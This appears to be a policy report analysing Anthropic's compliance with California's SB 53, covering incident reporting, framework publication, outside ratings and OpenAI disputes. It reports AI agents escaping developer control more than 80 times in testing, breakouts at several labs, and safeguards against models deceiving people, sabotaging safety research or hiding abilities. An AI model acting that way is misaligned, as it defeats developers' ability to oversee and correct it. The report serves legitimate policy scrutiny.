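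California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then took a different route, suing OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily limited records. OpenAI says that it has been transparent, that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that every major AI lab has faced the same problem.

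The allegations are unproven, but if the figure of 80 is right, a company can lose control of its models many times without SB 53 requiring it to report any of those events. In Carnegie's November report on the law, Ziosi and coauthors say that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential.

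### Has Anthropic reported an incident?

There is no public record of Anthropic reporting a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but it has disclosed incidents elsewhere. A few days after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. Constantin wrote that none of these events triggered California's law. In October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed incidents involving government systems and that the White House had responded by requiring AI companies to report incidents.

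None of this shows whether Anthropic has filed a report in California. The public would see nothing if Anthropic had no reportable incident, if it reported one on time (the report would be confidential), or if it wrongly decided that an incident fell below the threshold.

Public silence is still some evidence that no incident that by definition involves death, injury or catastrophic damage has happened, because victims, hospitals or the police would probably know about it and the news could get out. It is much weaker evidence that no model has deceived Anthropic, because a model could do so during internal work and Anthropic could report it properly without any outsider having reason to suspect it.

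The public also cannot check whether Anthropic sent its summaries of internal use or what they contained. On the default schedule, Anthropic would have sent several during 2026.

### The annual reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures by covered employees.

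*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, lists the first incident report as due on 1 January 2027. The register has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the incident report.

The public would learn the most about Anthropic if Cal OES reported that it had reviewed no incidents from any developer, because that would mean it had reviewed none from Anthropic. Anthropic could still have had an incident that was awaiting review or that it had not reported. If Cal OES reported one or more incidents, the public would learn less about Anthropic, because Cal OES would not name the companies involved.

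## Do Anthropic's postings satisfy the law?

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic must publish its documents properly, cover what the law requires in them, and then follow its own framework. Outsiders can judge the first two largely from public documents, but judging the third depends mostly on evidence inside the company.

### Publishing "clearly and conspicuously"

SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. There appears to be no court ruling or official guidance on what the phrase means in this law, and very few people have commented on how it applies to Anthropic.

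An older state law, the California Online Privacy Protection Act, requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post their privacy policies conspicuously. A prominent link on the homepage meets this requirement, as does any other working link that a reasonable person would notice. A court would not have to read SB 53 the same way, but it might well apply a similar test.

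Anthropic has a good case that its posting of the FCF satisfies the law. The public can read the FCF free of charge in the Trust Center on the company's own website. Anthropic linked to it in the news post announcing it, system cards also link to it, and the Hub page mentions it in three places.

The case against Anthropic concerns the document's location and format. A news post becomes harder to find as newer ones appear, and the permanent links are less obvious. The Hub describes the FCF among voluntary commitments, where readers wouldn't expect to find a document the law requires, while the voluntary RSP has its own page.

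In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the FCF was hard to download or copy. The portal appeared to display the pages as images. Someone in the same discussion asked Claude to get around this, and Claude found a PDF that anyone with the right address could download. That person suspected Anthropic of disabling downloads on purpose, but the restriction may have come with the portal's software, which is made by the compliance company Vanta. Claude said that Vanta's portals do not show direct links to PDFs. It is unclear whether the portal still works this way.

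SB 53 does not require a downloadable file, and a document that anyone can read on a screen is published in the ordinary sense. But images are hard to search or quote, and people who use screen readers may not be able to read them. Images also make it harder to compare versions, which matters because Anthropic must justify any material change and has probably revised the FCF at least once.

Anthropic probably meets the requirement to publish the FCF, and it could remove most of the doubt by posting an ordinary PDF next to the RSP. Its position on the apparent revision is weaker. If, after December 2025, Anthropic added harmful manipulation to the risks the FCF covers and never published a justification, it broke the law, even if the FCF is easy to find. If it posted the justification only in the Trust Center, that may not be conspicuous enough, especially without a news post to direct readers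 there. System cards raise less doubt because Anthropic releases them on its website alongside its models.

### What the documents must contain

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, which is an easy requirement to meet. For example, a developer could probably satisfy the item on using third parties to assess risk by explaining that it hires outside testers when its managers think they would be useful. It would not have to name a tester, promise a minimum number of tests or give the testers any say over a release. A framework would fail if it skipped a topic or was too vague to describe an approach.

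The law also bans misleading statements, so a developer that describes safeguards it does not have could face a penalty. But a company that accurately describes a weak approach can still comply.

Anthropic's one-paragraph summary on the Hub mentions about half of the ten topics. It omits national and international standards, third-party assessment and the process for updating the framework. These omissions are weak evidence of a gap in the FCF, because a short summary has to leave things out and Anthropic is unlikely to have missed a whole topic in a document it wrote to meet this law.

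Anthropic's September 2026 system card addressed every item SB 53 requires in a transparency report, in far more detail than required, so the card's content probably complies.

### How outside assessors rate Anthropic's disclosures

Two outside assessments apply higher standards to Anthropic than SB 53 does. Neither is a legal test, so their grades don't show whether Anthropic has complied with the law.

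The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade among nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The experts judged each company against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their scores. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

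| Area | Anthropic's grade | Overlap with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B- | Close: how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Risk assessment | C+ | Partial: the law requires summaries of risk assessments but sets no standard for them |
| Governance and accountability | B | Partial: mainly whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | B+ | Partial: includes incident reporting, but also system prompts, voluntary pledges and lobbying |
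| Current harms | B- | Little: covers matters such as privacy, watermarking and military use |
| Existential safety | D+ | Little: covers long-term strategy and safety research |

The grade for safety frameworks is the most relevant. The institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to levels of risk. SB 53 allows either kind, so Anthropic could comply without making this change. Quantitative thresholds would make the FCF easier to enforce, because an outsider could compare a test result with a number.

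Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models measures how much companies disclose about building their models, rather than whether they comply with the law. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the center's December 2025 transparency index, awards one point or none for each piece of information. The first 18 points all concern training data, and Anthropic earned only three of them. It got credit for explaining how it acquires data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out, and for telling users when it trains on their data.

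Anthropic withheld much of the rest as proprietary, including the size of its training data and the sources it licenses. It added that disclosing licensed sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". The graders were strict and denied Anthropic the point for processing methods, although it had mentioned removing duplicates and classifying data. One reason was that the word "including" left open whether the list was complete.

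SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose any of this information about training data. The answers are about the Claude 4 models, and the index came out before the law took effect. The low scores show that a company can comply with SB 53 and still keep secret most of what it knows about its training data.

### Following the framework: the OpenAI example

SB 53 makes a company's description of its own practices legally enforceable, and a dispute over OpenAI shows how that might work. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

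OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

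OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

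Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without human help. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

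OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to go rogue. But the objection about timing is stronger, because a framework does little to restrain a developer if the developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model.

SB 53 does not explain how to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Its ban on misleading statements has a good-faith exemption, but its requirement that developers comply with their frameworks does not. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could therefore still violate the law.

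The allegation has had no known legal outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a second allegation, which the Midas Project made in September. The group said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. This allegation should be easier to settle, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document. There is no public sign that the state has sought a penalty under SB 53 over either allegation.

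### Could Anthropic face a similar dispute?

No watchdog appears to have publicly accused Anthropic of breaking the FCF. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His department also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Neither statement accuses Anthropic of anything.

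A similar dispute is most likely to arise over the harmful manipulation test whose result Anthropic classed as inconclusive when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Whether the release was consistent with the FCF depends on what the framework requires when a test result is inconclusive. If the wording is unclear, Anthropic would be in much the same position as OpenAI in February.

Anthropic would also have a defence that OpenAI lacked. Most manipulation falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could argue that the manipulation rules are in the FCF for European purposes and that California cannot enforce them. No court has decided whether the duty to comply covers everything in a published framework or only the parts about catastrophic risk.

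Anthropic could also face legal claims under laws other than SB 53. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI, brought under other state laws, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the state wins its claim that OpenAI misled people about safety, similar claims could cover statements in Anthropic's RSP, even though Anthropic has kept that policy outside its SB 53 framework.

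### The dispute over verification

SB 53 does not require anyone to check routinely that a developer follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The late amendments weakened one of these sources by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

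Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law against ten principles on a four-level scale and found no more than partial alignment with any of them. It rated accountability only "vague", mainly because the law does not mandate independent audits, and gave governance the same rating because there is no dedicated regulator.

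That criticism is too harsh, because large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. Some of the ratings also have little to do with catastrophic risk. For instance, the law scored zero on data stewardship partly because it has no provisions on intellectual property in training data. The criticism about audits is much stronger.

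In Carnegie's November report, Ziosi and coauthors defend the law's flexibility as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" but accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. They also leave open how detailed a framework should be, a question California will have to settle as it puts the law into practice.

One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Carnegie discloses the move and notes that he completed the work before it. Another coauthor has gone to Cal OES, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason not to treat the report as a detached assessment of the law, though they do not make its argument wrong.

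The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carnegie's argument for flexibility supports letting Anthropic choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but not leaving its compliance with them unchecked. An auditor could test whether a company follows its own framework without the state dictating what goes into it. The critics are therefore right that the lack of audits is a serious gap, and Carnegie's own call for stronger evaluation supports their view.

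The Midas Project's first allegation also partly supports both sides. The group could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published a framework and a safety report that outsiders could compare, as disclosure is meant to allow. But the group could not establish whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' judgement.

Anthropic voluntarily submits to some outside checks. It says independent parties review its Risk Reports, and it has worked with METR and with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. It is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic doesn't present any of these checks as an audit of its compliance with the FCF.

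Lawmakers are now moving towards mandatory checks, in line with recommendations the Governor of California released in November. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies about the proposal. Anthropic most likely supported it, since it had already backed yearly audits in Illinois.
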